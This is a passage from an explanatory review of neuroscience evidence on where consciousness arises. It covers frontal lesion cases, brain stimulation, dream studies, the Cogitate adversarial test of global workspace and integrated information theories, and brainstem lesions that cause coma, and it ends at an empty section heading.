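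Michel also argues that a patient's spontaneous reports cannot refute these theories, even in principle. According to GNWT, a person can report seeing red only if the workspace has made that information available. So if a patient with frontal damage says she sees red, her report is evidence that enough of her workspace survives. A supporter of higher-order theories can likewise argue that she must still be able to represent her own perceptions.

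This argument defends the theories' account of what consciousness is, but not their account of where in the brain it occurs. If someone with no prefrontal cortex could describe a sunset, a supporter of GNWT could say that the person's workspace was intact, but would have to accept that it lay elsewhere in the brain. The case against a prefrontal workspace therefore depends on how much of the prefrontal cortex the damage destroyed.

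Anatomists number areas of the cortex using Korbinian Brodmann's system. In *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (2021), Raccah, Block and Fox count areas 8 to 14 and 44 to 47 as prefrontal cortex, along with areas 24, 25 and 32 on the inner surface. The table compares that definition with the damage that Boly and colleagues list.

| Patient | Prefrontal areas with damage on both sides | Prefrontal areas missing from that list |
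|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 8–12, 24, 32, 45–47 | 13, 14, 25, 44 |
| KM | 9–12, 32, 45–47 | 8, 13, 14, 24, 25, 44 |
| Man injured by a spike | 10, 11, 24, 25, 32, 45–47 | 8, 9, 12–14, 44 |

The lists may be incomplete, and damage to an area need not destroy all of it. Still, KM and the man with the spike injury may both have kept area 8, which includes the frontal eye fields. These fields help control eye movements and attention, and damaging them in monkeys can cause neglect. Patient A is the stronger case because he lost area 8 too. If his experience still depended on prefrontal cortex, a small remnant must have been able to do what the whole normally does.

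The evidence about what Patient A experienced is also limited. The tour shows that he could seem normal in company, but it did not test his vision. Michel adds that patients may fail to notice what they have lost. Between 19% and 88% of people with hemianopia, depending on the study, are unaware that they are blind in half of their visual field. This is a good reason to distrust patients who report no change in vision. But if prefrontal cortex were necessary for any experience, Patient A should have lost far more than half of his visual field, and it is hard to believe that two neurologists would have missed that.

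The lesion cases make it unlikely that experience needs an intact prefrontal cortex, or even most of one, but they cannot show that a person could be conscious without one.

### Electrical stimulation

Implanted electrodes can deliver current as well as record. Doctors typically pass 2 to 10 milliamperes between two neighbouring contacts, at 50 pulses per second, and ask the patient whether anything has changed. They can also run sham trials, in which they only pretend to stimulate. Patients almost never report an effect on these trials, so they are probably not just saying what they think the doctor expects.

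In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated parts of the fusiform gyrus that respond to faces. This distorted how patients saw the faces in front of them, such as those of hospital staff. Later work found that only stimulation on the right side has this effect, although faces activate large areas of both hemispheres. Much of the activity recorded when people see a face therefore cannot be shown to be essential by disturbing it locally.

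Raccah and colleagues describe Fox and colleagues' survey of 1,537 stimulation sites in 67 patients. Stimulation had a noticeable effect about 67% of the time in areas devoted to a single sense or to movement, such as the primary visual cortex, but had no effect at any site in the most forward part of the prefrontal cortex.

Stimulating other prefrontal areas sometimes affects experience. In 22 patients, stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, produced an effect at 17% of 172 sites. The patients reported smells, tastes, bodily sensations and emotions, but never a change in what they saw. Stimulating the cingulate cortex gave two patients a strong feeling that they had to push through some coming difficulty. One compared it to driving into a storm. These results suggest that parts of the prefrontal cortex contribute to emotional experience.

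Raccah and colleagues found only five published studies that reported any effect other than movement from stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex, the region that matters most to GNWT and many higher-order theories. One patient seemed to see a church, a castle and a big room. Another thought of a children's summer game but had no image of it. A third said the doctor's face kept changing, without glasses one moment and with a hat the next.

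Only the changing face seems to fit what prefrontal theories predict. If prefrontal cortex makes existing perceptions conscious, disturbing it should alter or interrupt what the patient is already perceiving, not add something unrelated. This case is still ambiguous because the patient had seen similar faces while looking at the doctor's coat, so the faces may have been hallucinations.

How often stimulating an area produces effects is a poor guide to whether experience arises there. The primary visual cortex has one of the highest rates, yet it is probably an enabling condition for ordinary sight rather than the main correlate. A pulse there can produce flashes by sending signals on to later areas. Low rates also occur outside the front of the brain. Stimulation mostly produces no effect in the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain's inner surface, but few supporters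 of a posterior hot zone would conclude that every such area at the back is irrelevant to experience.

Disturbing prefrontal neurons may have less noticeable effects. Each neuron responds to many combinations of features, and information is spread over large groups of cells, whereas neighbouring cells in visual cortex tend to respond to similar things. A local current could therefore make a patient see a clear flash when applied to visual cortex, but cause only a faint disturbance when applied to prefrontal cortex. Raccah and colleagues accept that the effects could be too subtle for patients to report, but think that GNWT and higher-order theories should still predict some changes in perception.

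Asking "Did you experience any change?" could also miss a loss of awareness, because a person who stops noticing the left side of a room may have nothing to report. In 2005 Michel Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues caused temporary neglect of this kind in a patient by stimulating a bundle of fibres that ends in the lateral prefrontal cortex. They discovered it because the patient was marking the middle of lines at the time. Repeating the stimulation studies with a visual task would be a much better test.

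### Waking people from dreams

Sleepers can have vivid experiences without looking at anything, doing a task or preparing an answer. In a 2017 study, Francesca Siclari, Tononi and colleagues recorded sleepers' EEG, woke them and asked whether they had been experiencing anything just before. According to Boly and colleagues, people report dreaming in about 95% of awakenings from REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, and in about 60% of awakenings from other stages. Researchers can therefore compare dreaming with dreamless sleep within the same stage.

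The difference was mainly at the back of the brain. When people had been dreaming, slow EEG activity (1 to 10 cycles per second) was weaker over a posterior hot zone in the parietal and occipital lobes. The researchers monitored posterior activity as people slept and predicted whether someone in non-REM sleep was dreaming with 85% accuracy. Always guessing "dreaming" would be right after about 60% of ordinary awakenings from non-REM sleep. In REM sleep, activity at the back also predicted whether a dream contained faces, places, movement or speech, but activity at the front did not.

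These results support the hot zone as the neural correlate of both being conscious and the contents of consciousness. They are harder for GNWT to explain, because if dreaming requires a broadcast, prefrontal activity should differ between dreaming and dreamless sleep. A supporter of GNWT can reply that EEG missed the difference.

The front of the brain was involved to some extent. Boly and colleagues say that the zone may extend to the middle of the cingulate cortex. Frigato (2021) also notes activity in lower frontal and premotor areas, in a speculative paper called *The Neural Correlates of Access Consciousness and Phenomenal Consciousness Seem to Coincide*.

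Dream studies don't require reports during the experience, but they rely on reports afterwards. If someone dreams and forgets the dream before waking, the researchers will count that sleep as dreamless. So some of the difference in posterior activity could reflect whether people formed a memory of the dream.

### When frontal damage makes things harder to see

The best evidence for a prefrontal role in consciousness comes from experiments that measure small changes in perception. In *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness* (2009), Del Cul and colleagues showed masked stimuli for 16 milliseconds to people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. The patients had a higher threshold for seeing the stimulus than healthy people, so masking hid it from them more easily. The effect was clearest after damage to the left anterior prefrontal cortex. It remained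 when cues indicated where or when to attend, so a problem with attention is unlikely to explain it.

The damage reduced visibility more than accuracy. Once Del Cul and colleagues accounted for whether people said they had seen the stimulus, accuracy was essentially normal. This helps rule out the possibility that the patients were only more cautious about saying they had seen something.

The invented numbers in the table show why. A healthy person sees the stimulus on 60% of trials and answers a two-choice question about it. A patient reports seeing it on 40% of trials, either because fewer stimuli become visible or because the patient now says "not seen" on some trials that a healthy person would call "seen". The example assumes people answer correctly on 90% of those borderline trials.

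| | Reports seeing it | Correct when seen | Correct when unseen | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 60% | 95% | 55% | 79% |
| Patient for whom fewer stimuli are visible | 40% | 95% | 55% | 71% |
| Patient who is only more cautious | 40% | 98% | 67% | 79% |

If patients are only more cautious about reporting that they saw a stimulus, some fairly accurate trials move into the "unseen" group and raise accuracy there. If fewer stimuli become visible to them, accuracy within the "seen" and "unseen" groups stays the same, and overall accuracy falls by less than visibility does. Del Cul and colleagues found the second pattern.

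Boly and colleagues reply that the patients still saw the stimuli under easier conditions, so the damaged areas may adjust the activity that produces experience without being part of it. That reading fits the size of the effect. The study is good evidence that prefrontal cortex influences whether a weak stimulus becomes visible, but not that people need prefrontal cortex to see at all. (GNWT can explain a partial loss by partial damage, which again leaves the matter to patients with nearly complete damage.)

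Michel reviews further evidence of influence:

- In a 1981 study, monkeys with damage to the frontal eye field on one side saw two threatening objects, one on each side. They reacted only to the one on the same side as the damage, much as people with extinction do.
- Marie-Hélène Grosbras and Tomáš Paus found in 2003 that a magnetic pulse over the frontal eye field helped people detect a stimulus they would otherwise have missed. The pulse came 40 milliseconds before the stimulus.
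- In 2021 Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the lower frontal cortex while people looked at an ambiguous display. Their perception switched between the two interpretations less often.
- Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo temporarily inactivated part of the lateral prefrontal cortex in monkeys, also in 2021. The monkeys became worse at recognising objects, especially in difficult images, and activity representing those objects in the temporal lobe changed.

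The experiment on ambiguous displays complicates the conclusion that Frässle and colleagues drew from binocular rivalry without reports. Frontal cortex can affect when perception switches, so its activity is not always just a consequence of the switch. But influencing a switch is different from producing the experience before or after it. A pulse that arrives before the stimulus must work by preparing the visual system, since there is nothing to see yet. When a frontal area sends signals back to the temporal lobe, the experience may still depend only on what happens in the temporal lobe.

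Prefrontal cortex may also affect whether an animal is awake. Michel cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers reversed anaesthesia in rats by acting on the prefrontal cortex's acetylcholine system, which helps regulate arousal. The same treatment did not work at two sites in the parietal lobe. Raccah and colleagues point out that someone who locates experience in sensory areas can accept that prefrontal cortex helps control arousal. Prefrontal cortex would then be an enabling condition for experience.

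### Judging one's own perception

Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own mental processes. Suppose two people each answer 75% of questions about faint pictures correctly. One is usually more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, and the other is equally confident either way. They perceive the pictures equally accurately, but the first has better metacognition.

*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) found that people with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex were worse at judging the accuracy of their own perception but normal at judging the accuracy of their own memory. If they had misunderstood the confidence scale or used it carelessly, both kinds of judgement should have suffered, so the result supports a fairly specific role for this area in judging one's own perception.

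Magnetic stimulation has given less stable results. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues found that pulses over the prefrontal cortex made people less likely to rate a target as visible, without making them worse at identifying it. Daniel Bor and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2017, but it disappeared when they excluded about 30% of their volunteers. Other researchers have disputed the reasons for the exclusions.

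These findings matter more for higher-order theories than for others, because on those theories damage to the brain's representation of its own perceptions could change the experience itself. But a person can have a perception and still misjudge how reliable it is. Fleming and colleagues measured how accurately people judged their perceptions, so the results leave open whether their experience had changed.

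The finding also weakens the evidence from patients like KM. A patient with frontal damage who says her vision is unchanged is judging her own perception, and the damage may have made her worse at that.

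## A preregistered test of two theories in 256 people

Supporters of GNWT and IIT can each explain most of what frontal damage does to experience, partly because neither side had to say in advance which results would count against its theory. In 2018 a small group of researchers met in Seattle to plan an experiment that would require both sides to do so. Their project, the Cogitate Consortium, tested 256 people. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the main results in *Nature* in April 2025, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They reported that each theory had failed at least one test that its own supporters had accepted beforehand.

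### How the rivals agreed on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design an experiment together, write down what each side expects and what would count as failure, and let others run it. The Bernstein Network, a neuroscience association, traces the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Consciousness research particularly needed this approach because an experiment's methods were closely tied to the theory it supported. Mudrik (2025) cites a 2022 analysis by Yaron and colleagues, who could predict from the methods alone which theory an experiment would support. For example, an experimenter who asks participants to report their experience is more likely to find prefrontal activity.

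Stanislas Dehaene represented GNWT, and Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented IIT. The consortium preregistered the study, meaning it filed the predictions, analyses and criteria for passing or failing before running the final tests. Researchers with no commitment to either theory were supposed to collect and analyse all the data, but the project's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Boly as head of one of the sites that recorded from patients.

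The consortium scanned 120 people with fMRI, recorded brain activity in 102 with MEG, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. It used about a third of the fMRI and MEG data to settle the details of the analysis and kept the rest for the tests. After exclusions, the main results come from 73 people with fMRI, 65 with MEG and about 30 patients.

All participants did the same task. Pictures appeared one at a time in the middle of a screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds and were easy to see. They showed faces, objects, letters or "false fonts", meaningless symbols that look like letters. Each could face left, right or forwards. At the start of a block, people learned which two pictures to look out for, such as a particular face and a particular object. When the targets were a face and an object, the other faces and objects in that block were relevant to the task because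 people had to check them, while the letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks, these roles were reversed. The direction a picture faced and the time it stayed on screen never mattered to the task.

People pressed a key only for the targets, and they caught about 97% of them. The researchers focused on brain activity during all the other pictures, when people pressed no keys and, if the picture was irrelevant to the task, had little reason to judge it. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment indicated that people had consciously seen the irrelevant pictures too.

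The two sides made different predictions about three questions:

| Question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity carry information about what people see? | Mostly in posterior cortex, with nothing to gain from adding prefrontal activity | In prefrontal cortex as well |
| What happens while a picture stays on screen? | Posterior activity lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal cortex ignites 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears and again after it disappears, and is quiet in between |
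| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas with areas that respond to faces or objects, throughout the experience | Prefrontal cortex with the face and object areas, briefly |

### Decoding what people saw

Decoding means training a classifier to tell from brain activity what a person was shown. The researchers trained one on blocks in which faces and objects were irrelevant to the task and tested it on blocks in which they were relevant, then did the reverse. A classifier that succeeds in both directions must use activity that does not depend entirely on the task.

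A theory could pass only if both category (such as face or object) and orientation could be decoded in the brain areas it emphasises. Category had to be decoded for only one of the two pairings, and orientation for only one kind of picture. The table gives the clearest results, which came from faces and objects.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Method | Posterior cortex | Prefrontal cortex | Guessing |
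|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | Electrodes | Over 95% | About 70% | 50% |
| Face or object | fMRI | About 75% | About 60% | 50% |
| Direction a face was looking | Electrodes | About 95% | No better than guessing | 33% |
| Direction a face was looking | fMRI | About 45% | No better than guessing | 33% |
| Direction a face was looking | MEG | About 75% | 35% | 33% |

The MEG result for prefrontal cortex is barely above chance, and it may come from signals that spread forwards from the back of the brain. The two highest figures for orientation also make the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers combined several trials before classifying them.

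A failure to decode information is weak evidence on its own that the information is absent, so the researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are five times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of no effect is then five in six, or about 83%. For face orientation in the prefrontal electrodes, the Bayes factors in favour of no information were between 5.11 and 8.65. The fMRI data favoured no information in 34% to 55% of the small cubes into which the scan divides prefrontal cortex, favoured some information in 1% to 9%, and were inconclusive in the rest.

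These numbers apply only to signals the method could have detected. An electrode that records the combined activity of tens of thousands of neurons can give strong evidence that this combined activity does not vary with orientation, even when the activity of individual neurons varies with it a great deal.

Adding prefrontal activity to posterior activity did not improve decoding, and sometimes made it worse. In the electrode data the Bayes factor against an improvement was about 19,400 for faces and objects and 1,205 for the direction of a face. In the MEG data both were only a little above 3. An improvement would have counted against IIT, but the lack of one does not count against GNWT, because its supporters think prefrontal cortex broadcasts information already present elsewhere.

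GNWT's decoding prediction held for category but, apart from the doubtful MEG result, failed for orientation. IIT's held for both, but its supporters had never treated decoding as a critical test. Φ concerns the effects a system has on itself, while a classifier measures what an outside observer can read from it.

### While the picture stays on screen

A person who looks at a face for a second and a half seems to see it the whole time, and the two theories explain this differently. IIT's supporters expected continuous activity in posterior cortex, because on their theory the experience is a structure that exists only while the network is in the right state. GNWT's supporters held that the workspace needs an update only when its contents change. They expected prefrontal cortex to ignite when the picture appeared, store the information without detectable activity, and ignite again when the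 blank screen replaced it.

IIT would fail if posterior activity did not track how long the picture lasted, or if the information in that activity did not persist. GNWT would fail without brief prefrontal activity at both the start and the end of the picture. Either theory could pass if its prediction held for a single feature, such as category.

Of 657 posterior electrodes, 25 tracked how long a picture was shown. Twelve did so for every kind of picture, and these were mainly in the early visual areas. The other 13 did so mainly for one category, usually faces, and most of them were on the underside of the temporal lobe. IIT passed this test narrowly. Most face-selective electrodes responded only when the face first appeared, and 8 of 53 stayed active as IIT predicted.

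None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response to both the appearance and the disappearance of a picture, though 99 responded to the appearance of any picture and 24 to the appearance of pictures from a particular category. The same analysis found the double response in 10 electrodes over visual cortex, so it could detect the pattern. A looser, exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with a double response, but it responded about 0.15 seconds after the picture appeared and again about 0.15 seconds after it disappeared, well before the predicted time.

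The researchers also compared the patterns of activity that different pictures produced. If two faces produce more similar patterns than a face and an object do, the activity carries information about category. Repeating the comparison from moment to moment shows how long that information lasts. In posterior cortex, information about the picture's category and about which object it showed lasted as long as the picture did. In prefrontal cortex, information about category appeared briefly at the start of the picture but not at the end, and information about which object it showed never appeared.

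One result was also a problem for IIT. Posterior cortex carried only weak information about which way a face was turned, and that information was gone after half a second, although the face was still visible and participants presumably still saw which way it was turned. The MEG data supported neither theory's predictions about duration.

### Synchrony between areas

The researchers first measured whether fast oscillations in two areas kept a constant timing relative to each other, which both sides had accepted as a critical test. IIT predicted sustained synchrony between the early visual areas V1 and V2 and the areas that respond to faces or objects. GNWT predicted brief synchrony between prefrontal cortex and those same face and object areas.

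The synchrony that each theory predicted did not appear. In the electrode data, V1 and V2 synchronised with the face and object areas, but for less than 0.75 seconds and at 2 to 25 cycles per second, much slower than the gamma oscillations that IIT's supporters had specified. Most of this synchrony came from both areas responding to the picture at the same moment. The Bayes factors against the predicted synchrony ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 for IIT and from 2.62 to 5.32 for GNWT, so some of this evidence is very weak.

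The researchers then tried a second measure, dynamic functional connectivity, which shows whether signals in two areas grow stronger and weaker together. Signals can do this even if their peaks don't line up, and strength is easier to measure than timing in a noisy recording. This time, after they removed the average response to the picture, activity in prefrontal cortex briefly rose and fell with activity in both the face and object areas, within the period that GNWT's supporters had predicted. Connections with V1 and V2 were again short-lived.

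This is partial support for GNWT. The consortium had not preregistered the measure, and added it because the planned one had found no connectivity, so the result needs repeating before it can count as strong evidence. The patients also had 472 electrodes in prefrontal cortex and only 12 in V1 and V2, which made the connections GNWT predicts far easier to find than those IIT predicts. fMRI, which covers both regions evenly, linked the fusiform face area to V1 and V2 and to the lower frontal lobe. But it found no such links for objects, and it is too slow to show whether a connection lasts.

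### What seeing everything leaves out

Participants saw every picture, so the study cannot compare seen pictures with unseen ones. Posterior activity that lasts as long as a face is shown might be part of experiencing the face, or processing that would have occurred without any experience. The patient GK's visual cortex, for example, responded to faces he did not notice. A successful prediction in this study is therefore only weak evidence that the activity is a correlate of consciousness.

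Decoding has a related weakness, because a classifier can often use information that the rest of the brain does not. A classifier could presumably tell a face from a chair using recordings from the retina, but nobody thinks the experience occurs there. The study did not disrupt any signal to test whether the brain uses it.

Ferrante and colleagues answer that they set out to challenge two theories, not to find the correlate. If people plainly see a picture while a supposedly necessary mechanism is missing, the mechanism is not necessary, and showing this does not require an unseen picture. This seems right, and it means that failed predictions deserve more weight than successful ones. But the argument holds only if people were conscious of the specific thing being tested, such as the direction of a face or the moment a picture vanished, and the memory test could not settle whether they were.

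### How each side replied

Dehaene (2025), in a reply published with the paper, emphasises what GNWT got right. Even for irrelevant pictures, prefrontal cortex ignited for about 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and the activity depended on what the picture showed. IIT's supporters had not predicted this. He adds that any physiologist would expect sustained activity in visual cortex, since visual neurons keep responding selectively under general anaesthesia, and that the study tested none of IIT's mathematics.

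Dehaene attributes the missing second ignition to the participants. They may have been aware of each picture briefly and then thought about something else, without noticing when it disappeared, or they may never have been aware of which way it faced. People in the MEG study had to watch 1,440 pictures, so their minds probably wandered. But the agreed design assumed that people would experience each picture for as long as it was shown, and the blank screen that followed was a visible change. If lapses of attention can excuse a missing ignition, supporters of his theory need an independent way to detect them. He proposes asking people in detail how long they kept each picture in mind.

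His other explanation is that prefrontal cells with different preferences lie mixed together, so large electrodes and scanners blur their signals together. The no-report recordings from monkeys give this some support. In a lecture in February 2026, Dehaene cited similar results from flash suppression, in which a picture suddenly shown to one eye hides the picture in the other. Such mixing could explain why orientation was hard to decode in people, but it explains the missing second ignition less well, because the same electrodes easily picked up the first one.

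The predicted timing of ignition has also become more flexible. Dehaene now accepts that ignition can begin at about 200 milliseconds, well before the P3b, which he once associated with it. A separate reply from GNWT's side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, gives the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds, whereas the preregistered window was 300 to 500. Its main objection is that a study without unseen pictures could not test the theory's central claim about how conscious and unconscious processing differ.

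By contrast, Boly, Koch and Tononi (2025) conclude that the results support their claim that posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness and prefrontal cortex is not necessary. They suggest that some frontal areas might contribute a more abstract aspect of seeing a face, and predict that people would still see faces if those areas stopped working.

They blame the missing synchrony mainly on the shortage of electrodes in V1 and V2. They also point out that the researchers relaxed the preregistered rule that electrodes had to show sustained activity, and so included sites where nobody should have expected sustained synchrony. Small eye movements become more frequent after half a second, and these could shift the image onto different cells in V1. Finally, the prediction may have been for the wrong frequencies. The first two points are good reasons to treat the test as inconclusive. The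 last changes the theory's prediction after the result, much as the wider window for ignition did.

The data don't establish the claim that posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness, because all the participants had working prefrontal cortex. Evidence about what posterior cortex can do without prefrontal cortex still comes mainly from people with frontal damage.

Some of the results that favor IIT also favor recurrent processing theory, and the results that count against GNWT also count against some higher-order theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) argues that a failed prediction counts against every theory that makes it.

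### The bet and the charge of pseudoscience

The consortium first presented its final results in June 2023, at a conference in New York. In 1998 Koch had bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years. At the conference, Koch conceded and handed over the wine, partly because the results left two of the most prominent theories differing on which part of the brain to look in.

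Some news reports presented the results as a success for IIT. In September 2023, 124 researchers, including Hakwan Lau, responded with an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions about posterior cortex that other theories share and that do not follow from IIT's core. They also said that the core implies that some very simple systems are conscious, including networks of logic gates that are doing nothing, and that nobody knows how to test this. Other researchers who had doubts about IIT objected to the label, including Chalmers, who thought it wildly disproportionate.

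The argument resumed in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. A large group of critics expanded the case against IIT, claiming that its central commitments are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied that the real disagreement is over approach, since their critics start with what the brain does and hope to reach experience from there, while IIT starts with experience and works toward the brain. In a third article, Àlex Gómez-Marín and Anil Seth argued that a theory can be strange, and even wrong, without being unscientific.

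The Cogitate study supports part of each position. IIT's supporters made a risky prediction about synchrony, published it in advance and saw it fail, which is unusual for pseudoscience. But the failure did not refute IIT's mathematics. Nobody can currently calculate Φ for a human brain, so the link between the equations and the posterior hot zone is an informed guess about anatomy, which supporters could replace while keeping the equations. Ferrante and colleagues make the same point about GNWT, whose supporters could keep the idea of a broadcast and move the workspace away from prefrontal cortex. The critics have a stronger case when they object to what IIT implies about simple systems, because GNWT has no comparable implication. An odd implication is a reason to doubt IIT, but it does not show that the theory is unscientific.

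### Further tests

The consortium designed a second experiment to supply the missing comparison. The Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* describes a video game so absorbing that players sometimes fail to notice clearly visible pictures in the background. In one third of trials, the game stops just after the picture and the player reports whether they saw anything. According to *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, the researchers use these trials to train a classifier to recognise the brain activity that accompanies a "yes". They then use the classifier to sort the other trials into seen and unseen. Players therefore make no report on most trials, but the classifier learns from the trials where they do, so it could pick up signs that a player is preparing to answer. In July 2026, ARC-COGITATE's *Publications* listed no paper with the results.

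Another group, funded by the same foundation, is repeating the first experiment in macaque monkeys and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published the plan, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, in February 2026, before any results. The animals see pictures or hear sounds that are easy to perceive, and respond to only some of them. Thin probes record the firing of individual neurons, which should show whether large electrodes missed information in prefrontal cortex.

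The protocol contains two revisions to GNWT. Its supporters now expect an ignition when a picture disappears only if the animal is aware that it has gone, and the theory can pass the test without this ignition. They also expect the workspace to maintain a picture actively for as long as the animal is conscious of it, whereas in the human study they had predicted that the picture would be stored without sustained neural activity.

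The researchers will also interfere with prefrontal cortex, by passing current through it in monkeys and by using light to silence its neurons in mice. They will then try to decode the picture from areas further back. GNWT passes if the interference changes decoding from posterior parietal cortex in monkeys and reduces it in mice. IIT passes if decoding from parietal or sensory areas stays better than guessing. Both theories would therefore pass if accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. If decoding did not change, supporters of GNWT could still say that the animal was processing the picture without seeing it, because the plan, like the first human study, includes no unseen pictures.

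The foundation has set up five adversarial collaborations in all. One of the others, Intrepid, compares IIT with theories that the brain constructs experience by predicting its sensory input. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, published in January 2026, describes a planned Intrepid experiment on the small gap in each eye's view where the optic nerve leaves the retina. IIT's supporters predict that differences in how cells connect there should distort a person's sense of space, even where the cells are inactive. This prediction is much more specific to IIT than any in the Cogitate study, because most other theories give inactive cells no part in experience.

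## Brainstem and thalamus: damage that removes consciousness altogether

Everyone in the Cogitate study was conscious throughout, so the study could only compare one experience with another. Damage to a small part of the upper brainstem can end all experience. Most neuroscientists think this happens because the brainstem keeps the cortex awake, and the cortex produces experience. A minority think the brainstem produces some experience by itself.

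### How the brainstem keeps the cortex awake

A cortex cut off from the rest of the brain falls into slow waves like those of sleep, so something beneath it must supply a steady signal that keeps it awake. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) traces the search for the source of that signal. The physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the brainstems of cats at different heights. When he cut between the brainstem and the spinal cord, the cats' EEG still alternated between sleep and waking, but when he cut through the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, the EEG showed only slow waves and the cats were in a coma.

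Later researchers cut the pons, just below the midbrain, and found that moving the cut a few millimetres could determine whether the EEG was normal or comatose. The critical tissue lies in the tegmentum, the core of the upper brainstem. According to Grady and colleagues, this is the only place in the nervous system where a single small lesion can cause coma.

Signals from the tegmentum can reach the cortex through the thalamus, or through the hypothalamus and basal forebrain. The route through the thalamus, which many researchers considered essential for decades, does not appear to be necessary for wakefulness. Cats that had lost nearly all of the thalamus were awake and moving within one to three days, and rats with similar damage slept and woke for normal amounts of time. In people, damage confined to the thalamus does not eliminate wakefulness either. Wakefulness also persists in the vegetative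 state, however, so these results do not show whether the cats experienced anything.

Researchers still do not know which cells in the tegmentum matter. Several groups of cells there and nearby release chemicals such as noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine, and drugs that act on these chemicals can make people drowsy or alert. Yet animals lacking any single one of these chemicals, or the cells that make it, stay awake for most of their usual waking hours. Perhaps many groups help maintain wakefulness, and coma follows only when most of them fail. Or there may be an essential group that nobody has identified. Grady and colleagues think the sharp boundary between harmless and coma-causing cuts supports the second explanation.

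### Brainstem lesions that cause coma

Brain scans can locate the critical area in people. *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not, because mapping only the first group might simply show where brainstem damage is common. Damage to one small region, towards the back and side of the upper pons, was significantly more common in the coma group. The counts behind this table are in Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’*.

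| | Coma | No coma |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion included the region | 10 | 1 |
| Lesion missed the region | 2 | 23 |

The match is close, but Fischer and colleagues used the same 36 patients to find the region, so the match would probably be weaker in a new group. The two people whose coma followed damage elsewhere show that other places matter too. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, a 2025 review, adds that coma after a severe head injury usually reflects combined damage to several parts of the arousal network.

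Fischer and colleagues then used fMRI scans of healthy people to find cortical areas whose activity rose and fell with activity in the brainstem region. They found two, one in the anterior cingulate cortex and one in the left anterior insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. The connection between these two areas was weaker in patients with disorders of consciousness, and was more disrupted than other brain networks.

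This does not show that consciousness depends on either area. Patient A's damage included this part of the cingulate cortex on both sides, and he was plainly conscious. The weaker connection in the patients could also be an effect of unconsciousness rather than its cause.

*Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compared 171 people with cortical lesions, of whom 16 had lost consciousness for a prolonged period, 91 briefly and 64 not at all. No single damaged site explained who lost consciousness, but the lesions most likely to cause unconsciousness were in areas that are usually more active when the back of the brainstem is less active. Loss of consciousness may therefore depend on damage to a widespread network, and no one part of the cortex seems as critical as the region in the pons.

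The MGH Center for Neurotechnology and Neurorecovery's *Neural network that sustains wakefulness in humans* (2024) describes how Brian Edlow and colleagues mapped the physical connections between the arousal system and the cortex. They used MRI that traces nerve fibres to scan the brains of three people who had died without neurological disease, and stained sections of tissue to identify the cells. The fibres connected arousal sites in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and basal forebrain with one another and with the default mode network, a group of cortical areas that researchers associate with awareness. Using scans of living people, the team then identified the ventral tegmental area, a cluster of dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain, as a hub between the two systems.

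A hub in a network need not be essential to it. Grady and colleagues report that destroying this area and its neighbour in cats and rats caused lasting insomnia, not coma. Temporarily silencing the area's dopamine cells in mice cut their time awake by roughly 30%. Edlow's map shows how arousal signals could reach the cortex, but finding out which connections matter requires experiments that interfere with them.

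### Living without a cerebellum

The cerebellum, below the back of the cortex, contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. Feng Yu and colleagues described a woman who found out at 24 that hers was missing. They report, in a passage quoted in ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing*, that she could not stand unaided until she was four, walk unaided until she was seven, or speak intelligibly until she was six.

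*Small but Mighty*, an article about myths concerning the cerebellum, points out that such people have problems with both movement and thinking in every well-studied case, though popular accounts sometimes present them as unaffected. They are still plainly conscious, so the cerebellum is not necessary for consciousness. The number of neurons in a structure is also a poor guide to its importance, since losing a small part of the pons can remove consciousness, while losing the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, does not.

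The way neurons connect may matter more. Supporters of IIT often point out that the cerebellum consists largely of separate circuits working in parallel, which would give it little of the integration that their theory requires. The woman's case does not rule out that the cerebellum contributes to some experiences in other people, because her brain developed without one and may have compensated.

### Rousing anaesthetised monkeys

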